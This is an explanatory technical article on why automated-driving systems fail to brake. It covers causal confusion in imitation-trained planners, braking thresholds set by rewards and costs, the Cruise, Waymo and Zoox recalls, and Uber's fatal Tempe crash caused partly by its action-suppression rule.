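Codevilla and colleagues measured the inertia problem only in stationary cars, where it causes needless waiting. They did not test whether a moving car keeps moving for the same reason, which would be far more dangerous. They also compared two networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting numbers and the order of its training examples. One had more collisions and seemed more prone to hitting other vehicles from behind, while the other often stopped when there was no danger. The researchers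 did not trace the collisions to copying, but the comparison shows that chance in training can push a network towards missed or false braking, even with identical data.

### ChauffeurNet

Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, had already reported in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) that a network trained purely by imitation could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples and separate software for perception and control.

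To discourage the network from copying the car's past motion, they randomly removed that motion from its input during training, so it also had to learn to drive from the rest of the scene. They also altered recorded drives to create situations that good drivers avoid, such as collisions and leaving the road. Imitating those drives exactly would have taught the network to crash, so they added penalties for collisions and other undesirable events, along with a term that encouraged progress. In simulation, the resulting network handled complex situations and responded to the right causes. It also drove a real car, but that demonstration did not measure how often the car would fail to brake.

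Later tests of randomly removing past motion gave mixed results. De Haan and colleagues found it helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than their own method. Wen and colleagues found it did poorly on all six robots, scoring 223 on Hopper against 293 for ordinary imitation. Past motion is easy to remove in ChauffeurNet because it is a separate input, whereas in video it is spread across whole frames.

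Designers also cannot remove all information about motion, because a car's stopping distance depends on its speed. Codevilla and colleagues included the speed reading for this reason, even though it led to the inertia problem.

Other researchers try to direct the network to the parts of the image that matter. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a human was looking, and reports a further benefit from combining this with an earlier method that randomly blanks out whole objects.

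### Auditing a finished planner

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, looked for causal confusion in a planner that was already trained. They removed one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measured how far the planned path moved. They called this the object's influence, I. From the object's position, speed, type and detection confidence, they also calculated ρ, a score from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is that the object could affect the car. The core of the audit is the product

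I × (1 − ρ)

which is high when an object shifts the plan even though it is physically irrelevant, such as a parked car well away from the planned path.

Guo and colleagues applied the audit to SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. On average, a relevant object had 9.5 times the influence of an irrelevant one. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame had an average influence of 0.048, about the same as the average relevant object (0.046). They conclude that the planner's reliance on irrelevant objects is occasionally severe. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because it sets the largest of many values against an average. With about 50 objects audited per frame, one may stand out by chance.

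The test on SparseDrive was open-loop, meaning that the planner's output had no effect on what happened next. When the researchers masked the objects that the audit had flagged, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose only from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. They take this as evidence that the distance measure cannot detect causal confusion, but the flagged objects may also have had little effect on the driving.

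The audit is also designed to find needless reactions. In the researchers' synthetic test, a mock planner braked for mailboxes beside the road. If a planner ignores a pedestrian in front of the car, her influence and her audit score are both close to zero. Engineers could use the same measurements to look for missed braking by searching for objects with a high ρ and a low influence. They would need a further test for copying, because Guo and colleagues removed only other objects and reset the planner's memory before each frame.

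### Retraining to remove false associations

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modified the training of VAD, a research planner, in *CausalVAD*. They give the example of a network trained on recordings in which other cars brake mainly at intersections. Such a network may learn to slow down at intersections, even empty ones, and react sluggishly when a car brakes somewhere else.

Their method sorts the planner's internal descriptions of objects, lanes and road users into 19 typical contexts. Added modules estimate the part of each description that is predictable from the context alone and subtract it. This approximates the sum in the brake-light formula, with the typical contexts in place of z.

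In open-loop tests on nuScenes, CausalVAD's average distance from the recorded path was 0.54 m, against 0.74 m for the small version of VAD, and its collision rate was 0.11% against 0.44%. The researchers then gave both planners a false speed of zero, and the error rose to 4.80 m for CausalVAD and 6.94 m for VAD. They present CausalVAD's smaller error as a sign that it depends less on the car's own motion, but both errors were about nine times their normal values. CausalVAD's advantage was clearer with a false speed of 100 m/s, when its error was 6.01 m against VAD's 18.31 m. Some dependence on speed is legitimate, so this test cannot distinguish copying from normal use of the speed reading.

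Tang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions affect what happens next. On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes in CARLA, the driving score rose from 42.73 to 49.83 and the share of successful routes from 14.18% to 19.42%. In one example, another car cuts in. VAD doesn't slow down in time, and its attention is mostly on its own past path. CausalVAD slows down, with its attention on the other car. VAD's failure is the missed braking that the brake-light example predicts, but the researchers selected this single case, and attention maps do not prove what caused a decision.

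Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, argue that the recorded human path is itself part of the problem, because it reflects driving style and small control errors as well as the road. They therefore train the planner mainly on targets from its own perception system. The planner learns to choose a lane and follow its centre line. When its planned path would overlap with the predicted path of another road user, training adds a penalty:

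penalty = max(0, β − distance)

The penalty grows as the two get closer, and it is zero once they are at least a distance β apart.

Their planner scored 78.08 on Bench2Drive and completed 48.64% of routes. It succeeded in 55% of the emergency-braking scenarios, compared with 18.64% for VAD. Any collision, traffic violation, or failure to reach the destination counts as a failure in these scenarios, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the car didn't brake. The researchers measured how much each part of the method contributed only for merging and overtaking, where average success rose from 14.89% with imitation to 54.17% with the full method. They did not show which part improved emergency braking, or that less causal confusion was the reason.

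A version trained without any imitation gives more direct evidence against judging planners by how closely they match human driving. Its average distance from the recorded path was 2.89 m, compared with 0.87 m for the version trained by imitation, but it succeeded in 33.40% of merging and overtaking scenarios, more than twice the imitation version's rate.

Results are difficult to compare between these studies. Huang and colleagues list a driving score of 34.28 for the small version of VAD, while Tang and colleagues obtained 42.73 when they reimplemented it. This difference of more than 8 points is larger than the improvement of about 7 points that Tang and colleagues report for CausalVAD.

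### Whether reinforcement learning solves the problem

In reinforcement learning, the network's own actions produce its history. A network that keeps repeating "don't brake" hits the pedestrian and receives the collision penalty, so training discourages copying. De Haan and colleagues' interventions worked for a similar reason, since the total reward from a few dozen runs was enough to identify the misleading input. The penalty is a good reason to expect less copying after reinforcement learning, provided that training includes situations where the car has to stop.

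However, someone then has to decide how much a collision should cost. Suppose that stopping costs the network b points of lost progress, a collision costs C points, and stopping would avoid a collision that has probability p. A network that maximises its expected reward brakes when

p > b / C

If the penalty is b = 1 for a needless stop and C = 100 for a collision, the network brakes when the risk is above 1%. With C = 20, the threshold is 5%. If a pedestrian at the kerb has a 3% chance of stepping out, the network trained with C = 100 brakes and the one trained with C = 20 does not. The second network may have estimated the risk correctly. It keeps going because its designers set the penalty for a needless stop too high relative to the penalty for a collision, not because of causal confusion. Raising the collision penalty would also make the car stop more often for people who stay on the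 pavement.

Huang and colleagues' results include an example of this trade-off, although they added their collision penalty to imitation learning. With the penalty but without the lane targets, success in merging rose from 16.46% to 25%, while success in overtaking fell from 13.33% to 6.67%. They suggest that the planner had become too cautious around stationary obstacles.

Developers can instead train a second network to infer the reward from human judgements, but that network can suffer from causal confusion too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by Tien and colleagues, who trained reward networks on comparisons between pairs of robot movements. In all three tasks, the networks learned to reward the wrong things, even when trained on many comparisons. Every method of collecting the comparisons was prone to this problem.

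The same thing could happen in driving, which Tien and colleagues did not study. If people prefer videos in which a car slows down for pedestrians, and most of those videos show marked crossings, the reward network may learn to reward slowing down at crossings. Reinforcement learning would then train the car to slow down at empty crossings but do little to train it to stop for people crossing elsewhere.

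### Production cars

None of these experiments tested the planner of a car on sale or a robotaxi in commercial service, so they cannot show how often production cars copy their own past actions. Reinforcement learning after imitation should reduce copying. But every planner needs the car's speed, and a sequence of speeds reveals whether the car was just braking.

An engineer with the vehicle's logs could check for copying after a crash by replaying the last few seconds and changing only the record of the car's previous actions, so that the brakes appear to be on already while the pedestrian and the car's speed stay the same. If the planner's decision changed from continuing to stopping, this would be strong evidence that copying had contributed to the crash.

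## Three robotaxi recalls for braking late after a wrong prediction

Robotaxis from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have all hit vehicles they had already detected. Nobody was hurt in these crashes. In its recall filing, each company blamed a wrong prediction of how the other vehicle would move.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. Cruise described the sequence in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it submitted to NHTSA. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The bus then moved into the car's lane, so its rear section hid the front, and a few seconds later the bus slowed down.

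The system kept an estimate of the bus's front section after losing sight of it. This is normally sensible, because a car that lost track of every pedestrian who walked behind a parked van would be dangerous. But the estimate had the hidden front still moving forward, so the system predicted that the rear would follow, even while the rear was slowing down directly ahead. The car braked too late, according to the company's account as reported by Wessling (2023) in *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*.

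Better sensors would probably not have helped. Philip Koopman, a professor who works on self-driving safety, made this point to San Francisco officials seven months later. His slides, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (Koopman, 2023), contrasted the promise that a robotaxi with lidar, cameras and radar "would never rear-end a city bus" with the software defects that appeared after deployment.

Even a brief wrong prediction can cause a crash like this. The filing gives neither the gap nor the speeds, but suppose, for illustration, that a car follows 5 m behind a bus at the same speed, and the bus brakes gently at 2 m/s². If the car doesn't respond, the gap shrinks by t² metres in t seconds, so the car hits the bus after 2.2 seconds at a closing speed of 4.5 m/s (10 mph).

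### Waymo and the towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car struck the same pickup. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), reports low relative speeds for both contacts.

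When a truck tows a pickup backwards, the pickup's front wheels, which steer, are at the back. If those wheels are turned, the pickup can travel at a constant angle to the truck instead of lining up behind it. Waymo wrote that its software could mispredict the motion of a vehicle in this position, and its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch".

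Most vehicles travel in the direction they point, and most trailers swing back into line. Software that relied on either pattern might have predicted that the pickup would soon leave the lane. This is a guess, because Waymo didn't describe the path its software predicted or say when the cars braked. It is reasonable to infer from the collisions that they braked late, but Waymo's account, unlike Cruise's, doesn't establish this.

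The repeat collision is important because both cars belonged to the same fleet. The risk from an unusual situation is

P(crash) = P(meeting it) × P(crash, once met)

Waymo emphasised the first factor and called such encounters exceptionally rare. But two collisions with the same pickup within minutes suggest that the second factor was high. Two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers would judge the oddly towed pickup separately, and the second might well get it right.

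### How a prediction leads to a decision not to brake

In an invented example, a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h, and a car is waiting in a driveway 27 m ahead. The car has an 80% chance of staying there and a 20% chance of pulling out and blocking the lane. In one second, it will be obvious which it will do. For now, the planner can keep the robotaxi at the same speed, brake mildly at 2 m/s² or brake hard at 6 m/s².

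If the robotaxi holds its speed and the car pulls out, the robotaxi has 13.1 m left and needs 16.1 m to stop, even if it then brakes hard without delay. It hits the car at about 21 km/h. If it has braked mildly for that second, it can stop with about 2 m to spare. Suppose the developers have given the outcomes these costs:

| Choice for the next second | Car waits (80%) | Car pulls out (20%) | Average cost |
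|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Brake mildly | 1 | 15 | 3.8 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A planner that considers only the most likely future uses the first column of costs and holds its speed. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes this approach as one that "implicitly commits to one most-likely evolution" of the scene. A planner that weighs both futures uses the last column and brakes mildly. Both planners have detected the car and have the same prediction.

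A planner could also prepare for the worst case, however unlikely. It would then compare the worst outcome in each row and brake hard. Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021) reject this approach in *LookOut* because it produces hard braking for very unlikely events.

The table assumes that the planner can choose again after a second. Many planners that weigh several futures still look for a single trajectory that does well on average over the next few seconds. Cui and colleagues, some of whom worked at Uber's self-driving unit, built a planner that chooses one immediate action and prepares a separate continuation for each future. It minimises

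max c(a, Y) + Σ p(Y) g(a, Y)

where a is the immediate action and Y is a possible future. The first term is the highest cost that the action could have in any of the futures. In the second term, p(Y) is the probability of a future and g(a, Y) is the cost of the best continuation if it happens.

In simulations based on difficult recorded scenes, this planner had a collision rate of 7.93%, compared with 12.80% for a planner that used the same predictions but chose one trajectory by average cost. It also travelled further, so it did not avoid collisions simply by driving more slowly. The sample may have been small, however. All the published collision rates are consistent with 164 simulations, in which case the two planners had 13 and 21 collisions.

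*RACP* (2024) notes that keeping options open can ensure safety only if the other driver's intention is clear by the time the plans diverge. A driver who creeps forward may not reveal that intention until too late.

### Zoox and the car that stopped

On 8 April 2025, a car in Las Vegas moved out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting it.

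Predicting that the car would enter the lane made this crash more likely, although such a prediction may seem cautious. The robotaxi presumably steered right to pass behind the car, which is safe only if the car keeps going. Braking harder from the start would have helped whether or not the car stopped.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox wrote that above 40 mph (64 km/h) its vehicles could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car encroaching "incrementally" on the lane would proceed. The public statement instead describes the car as "quickly approaching" the lane. The prediction looks worse if the car was creeping forward, because it could easily have stopped, whereas it is fairly reasonable to be confident that a fast-moving car will keep going.

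The filing doesn't explain why the limit is 40 mph. Possibly the prediction is also wrong at lower speeds, but the robotaxi still has enough room to brake. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 22 m to stop from 30 mph and about 44 m from 45 mph.

### What "inaccurately confident" means

A system's predictions are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 waiting cars a 1% chance of pulling out. With good calibration, about 10 of them pull out. If 200 do, the system is overconfident that they will wait.

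Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of weighing several futures. In the driveway example, suppose the real chance that the car pulls out is still 20%, but the system estimates it at 1%. The average cost is then 1.00 for holding speed and 1.14 for braking mildly, so the planner holds speed. It would brake mildly if the estimate were above about 1.2%. The planner's method and costs haven't changed, and it still considers the future in which the car pulls out.

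*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) studies the problem with a small simulated robot moving among pedestrians. It links overconfident predictions to collisions and underconfident ones to the robot freezing. Extreme underconfidence can also be dangerous, because if a system spreads a pedestrian's possible positions over a wide area, the probability of meeting her at any one point may fall too low to trigger braking.

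They recommend checking predicted risks with measures such as the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For the 1,000 waiting cars, of which 200 pull out, predicting 1% for each car gives a score of 0.196, and predicting 20% gives 0.160.

Showing that a system is overconfident requires many cases, not one crash, because even perfectly calibrated predictions of 99% are wrong one time in a hundred. Zoox investigated its crash with simulation and analysis and may have had evidence from many cases, but its filing doesn't include the probability the system assigned or how often such predictions were wrong.

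A common training method can produce misleading probabilities. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that propose many possible paths, often 64, for each road user. Training adjusts only the path closest to what really happened. This winner-take-all rule keeps the paths varied, but it tends to split one manoeuvre into many similar paths, each with a small share of the probability.

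The split becomes dangerous if the system passes only the most probable paths to the planner. Suppose a network assigns a 60% probability to the car waiting, spread over six paths at 10% each, and 40% to the car pulling out, spread over 20 paths at 2% each. If the system keeps only the six most probable paths, the car waits in all of them, and the planner receives no path in which it pulls out, even though the network assigned that outcome a 40% probability.

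Waymo developed two of the designs that Wu and colleagues list, Wayformer and MultiPath++. Both merge similar paths before passing them on, which should reduce this loss. Waymo didn't identify the design of its recalled software in its filing.

### Whether the predictions were learned

All three companies have described their prediction software as learned, though not in their recall filings:

- Cruise engineering manager Sean Harris referred to "our machine learning prediction system" in a post that VentureBeat (2020) quoted. An automatic tool compared each prediction with what the road user did next, and added cases with large errors to the training data.
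- Waymo's *VectorNet* (2020) presents a neural network for predicting behaviour. Waymo also said that its fifth-generation system, the one it later recalled, used machine learning for perception, prediction and planning, according to The Robot Report.
- Zoox's network produces a set of possible trajectories with probabilities for each moving road user. It looks up to about eight seconds ahead and updates ten times a second, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once*.

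None of the filings mentions machine learning. Cruise and Waymo left the cause as "not reported", and Zoox gave a shorter version of its defect description as the cause.

The Zoox crash has the strongest link to a learned component. The network outputs probabilities, and according to the filing, an overconfident prediction was to blame. However, other software may have adjusted those probabilities before the planner used them.

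Cruise's case is harder to classify as hand-written or learned. Its explanation, that the software predicted the rear section would follow the path of the front, suggests a hand-written model of two linked boxes, but a network could learn the same pattern from ordinary buses. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, but a release can contain new code, a newly trained network or both.

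Waymo's error could be a case of distribution shift if the training data contained few pickups towed backwards at an angle. A hand-written assumption that vehicles move in the direction they face could also have caused it.

In the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference MLconf, Cruise said that the single rule that cars follow their lanes is correct most of the time, and that the real challenge is the long tail of rare cases.

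### The fixes

The companies corrected the software quickly after a crash revealed the problem, but the affected versions had been in use for ten weeks to 21 months.

| | Cruise | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems recalled | 300 | 444 | 270 |
| Earliest affected software | 12 January 2023 | 17 March 2022 | 1 August 2024 |
| Crash | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023 | 8 April 2025 |
| Update complete | 25 March 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 17 April 2025 |
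| Days from crash to complete update | 2 | 32 | 9 |

Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later, it restarted them in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. By the third day, it had identified the cause and begun testing an update. The Cruise and Waymo filings mention no pause. Waymo began installing its update nine days after the crashes and spoke with NHTSA five times before deciding to file. All three companies updated every affected vehicle before filing their recalls.

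No filing describes what the engineers changed. The speed of the repairs doesn't show that the engineers changed hand-written code, because they can also correct a network's probabilities without retraining it. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that adjust only the network's output scores, fitting them to a separate set of examples. Wu and colleagues' remedies for winner-take-all training also work on networks that are already trained.

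Cruise claimed only that "this scenario" would not recur. The scenario required the car to see both sections of the bus and then lose sight of the front one, and the bus then to slow down close by, all within a few seconds. The broader error was to trust a prediction about something hidden over the measured motion of something visible, and it could also affect a car following a tram or a lorry with a trailer. According to The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that after resolving the root cause, his teams investigated how far "this kind of issue" had occurred before and might occur under other conditions. Cruise completed its investigation by 29 March 2023, before it filed the recall.

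Even if no similar crash followed, that would be weak evidence that a fix had worked. Cruise had one collision of this kind in a little over a million driverless miles. If that was the true rate, the chance of driving another million miles without a repeat was e⁻¹, or 37%, even without a fix. Simulations that varied the type of vehicle, the gap and how long the front stayed hidden would be more informative, but the filing includes no such results.

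Waymo and Zoox also said their updates fix the specific faults reported in their filings. To fix the whole class of errors, Zoox would need to calibrate its predictions about hesitant drivers better at every speed, including those at which its cars can usually stop in time.

Such a fix may slow the car down. In tests based on recorded pedestrian movements, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that better-calibrated predictions led to more successful plans but moderately longer journeys. A robotaxi that gives more weight to cars creeping out of driveways will also brake for many that then stop. Zoox had reason to be careful about extra braking. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company had already recalled software over a braking problem after two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists.

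## Uber's crash in Tempe: braking held back to avoid false alarms

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a self-driving car. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. When its software finally predicted an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers had written a rule to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

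Uber gave investigators its data and played back the sensor recordings for them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore contains a step-by-step record of what the software determined, which the robotaxi recall filings lack.

### The last six seconds

The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

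Uber's system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the label to predict the object's path. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It refined each prediction using the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
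|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
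| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, Herzberg would have moved about 6 m sideways between the first row and the last. Only the last prediction put her fully in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

The system never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A neural network probably chose the labels, but the agency doesn't describe how the classifier worked. The engineers chose to have the system discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, which made the wrong labels much more harmful. Anything moving steadily across a road will reach the next lane, whether it is labelled a bicycle, a vehicle or an unknown object.

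### One second without braking

Uber called its rule action suppression. It applied in an emergency, which the company defined as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. The system then did the following:

1. It withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during this second but received no warning.
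2. If braking within the two limits could now prevent the collision, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Step 2 could rarely help with a real hazard. By definition, an emergency was already beyond the limits, and another second of travel towards the obstacle put it further beyond them. The system would brake hard only if the danger had eased during that second, for example because the obstacle had moved.

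In Tempe, the one-second delay in braking ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, the safety driver took hold of the wheel, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car had slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Removing the wait alone would have changed little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Under a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, which is longer than the car had before impact. If it had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, it would have got there at about 23 mph. Police measured the car's maximum braking on that road at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s². Braking that hard without any delay, the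 car could have stopped in about 21 m.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a developmental system that produces false alarms. It objected to combining this pause with a design that did not brake when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, avoiding the collision. Most of that improvement came from predicting her path sooner. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

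### Volvo's emergency braking

The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

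The car could have missed the pedestrian by slowing down without stopping, because arriving later would have given her time to walk clear. The damage was slightly towards the car's passenger side, so she had already crossed more than half its width when it hit her.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo specified the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, which makes Volvo's result more believable.

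Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. Engineers could therefore resolve the conflict between the systems.

### The safety driver

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and for about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the console where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

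The agency also held Uber responsible for poor supervision. In autumn 2017, the company reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras, although it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing automation failures when they are rare.

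Action suppression depended on a driver who could take over within a second. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. A distracted driver was therefore unlikely to react in time. An attentive driver in Tempe would probably have braked before action suppression began, since Herzberg was in plain view.

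### Where to set the threshold

A system that brakes for every possible hazard is unusable, so its designers have to decide how likely a collision must be before the car brakes. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. The average costs of the two choices are:

- braking: (1 − p) × C_false
- not braking: p × C_miss

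Braking is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises to about 0.2%. Refusing to brake because a crash is unavoidable makes sense only if a slower impact is no better than a faster one.

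With such a low threshold, most braking near it will be unnecessary. When p is 0.2%, the car brakes unnecessarily 499 times for each real hazard. Engineers and passengers experience the false alarms but don't see the collision that braking prevents. This creates pressure to raise the threshold, even when doing so would cause more harm than it avoids.

Uber's rule tried to avoid the choice by waiting for more information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real, and assume, generously, that every false alarm clears up within the second. With C_false = 1 and C_miss = 1,000, waiting saves an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But if the hazard is real and a second's delay makes the collision unavoidable, waiting costs an average of

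0.1 × (1 − h) × 1,000

where h is the probability that the safety driver steps in successfully during that second. Waiting is worthwhile only if h is above 99.1%.

A one-second delay in braking is much less dangerous when the hazard is far away, because the car can still stop comfortably afterward. Uber's rule delayed braking only when the car already needed to brake very hard, which is when losing a second is most dangerous.

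### How a learned planner acquires a threshold

Uber's rule contained no value for p, but it did specify limits on braking and jerk and a one-second delay. Investigators could find these numbers and work out their effect, and Uber could change them.

A learned planner also has a braking threshold, though developers may not have chosen it deliberately. In reinforcement learning, the threshold results from the rewards and penalties, which developers may set to encourage smooth progress through traffic without working out how much risk will make the car brake.

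With imitation learning, the braking threshold comes from the recorded drivers. Suppose 100 recordings of a pedestrian near the kerb give the network identical inputs. In 30 of them, the driver braked after noticing something those inputs leave out, such as where the pedestrian was looking. A network that picks the most common action holds its speed in all 100 cases. It would brake only if more than half of the drivers had braked, however severe a collision would be. If the pedestrian steps out in five of the 100 cases, holding speed carries a 5% risk, about 50 times the threshold in the earlier calculation.

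Engineers can estimate a learned planner's braking threshold by moving a simulated pedestrian closer to the road in small steps and noting when the car begins to brake. The result applies only to the scenes and the planner version they tested. Retraining on new recordings can raise the threshold without anyone deciding to, whereas someone has to edit a number to raise a written threshold.

### When cars brake for nothing

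A needless stop, like those in Motional's tests, is dangerous when another vehicle is following closely. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't give the causes. Some of the test cars may have braked unnecessarily, but drivers also run into cars that stop for good reasons.

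Zoox's collisions with two motorcycles in April 2024 are more clearly linked to false braking. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle, which wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Each motorcycle hit the test vehicle from behind.

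Zoox argued to NHTSA that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the likely harm was low. It had updated its software by November 2024 and agreed in March 2025 to file a recall, citing transparency and NHTSA's position.

Cruise had a similar dispute with the regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car had braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible causes: a wrong prediction of the path of the road user behind, sensor readings that became less precise at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. In the first case, braking meant to avoid a collision could cause one, because it brings the car closer to the vehicle behind.

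Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did. In July 2024, NHTSA still asked Cruise to file a recall to close the investigation. The recall covered all 1,194 cars in Cruise's US fleet. Cruise reported that software updates to perception, prediction and planning had already reduced the risk significantly.

These collisions show that C_false depends on what is behind the car. If a motorcycle following closely makes a false stop 50 times as harmful, the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to about 4.8%. A planner should therefore brake more readily on an empty road than with a motorcycle close behind. Uber's fixed rule applied regardless of what was behind the car.

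False braking also matters more in a large fleet. NHTSA investigated it in 695,000 Teslas and closed the investigation in July 2026. If each of those cars braked without cause once a year, there would be about 1,900 false stops a day.

### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

Conventional driver assistance can also miss a stationary vehicle, as it did in two fatal crashes in 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. On 24 February, one hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 75 mph (120 km/h), killing its driver. On 3 March, another hit a stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72 mph (116 km/h) and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked in either crash.

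BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which Ford designed so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned about mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and about the effect of sudden braking on surrounding traffic. At 72 mph, a firm stop takes about 100 m, so the car must identify the obstacle from far away, where false detections are more likely.

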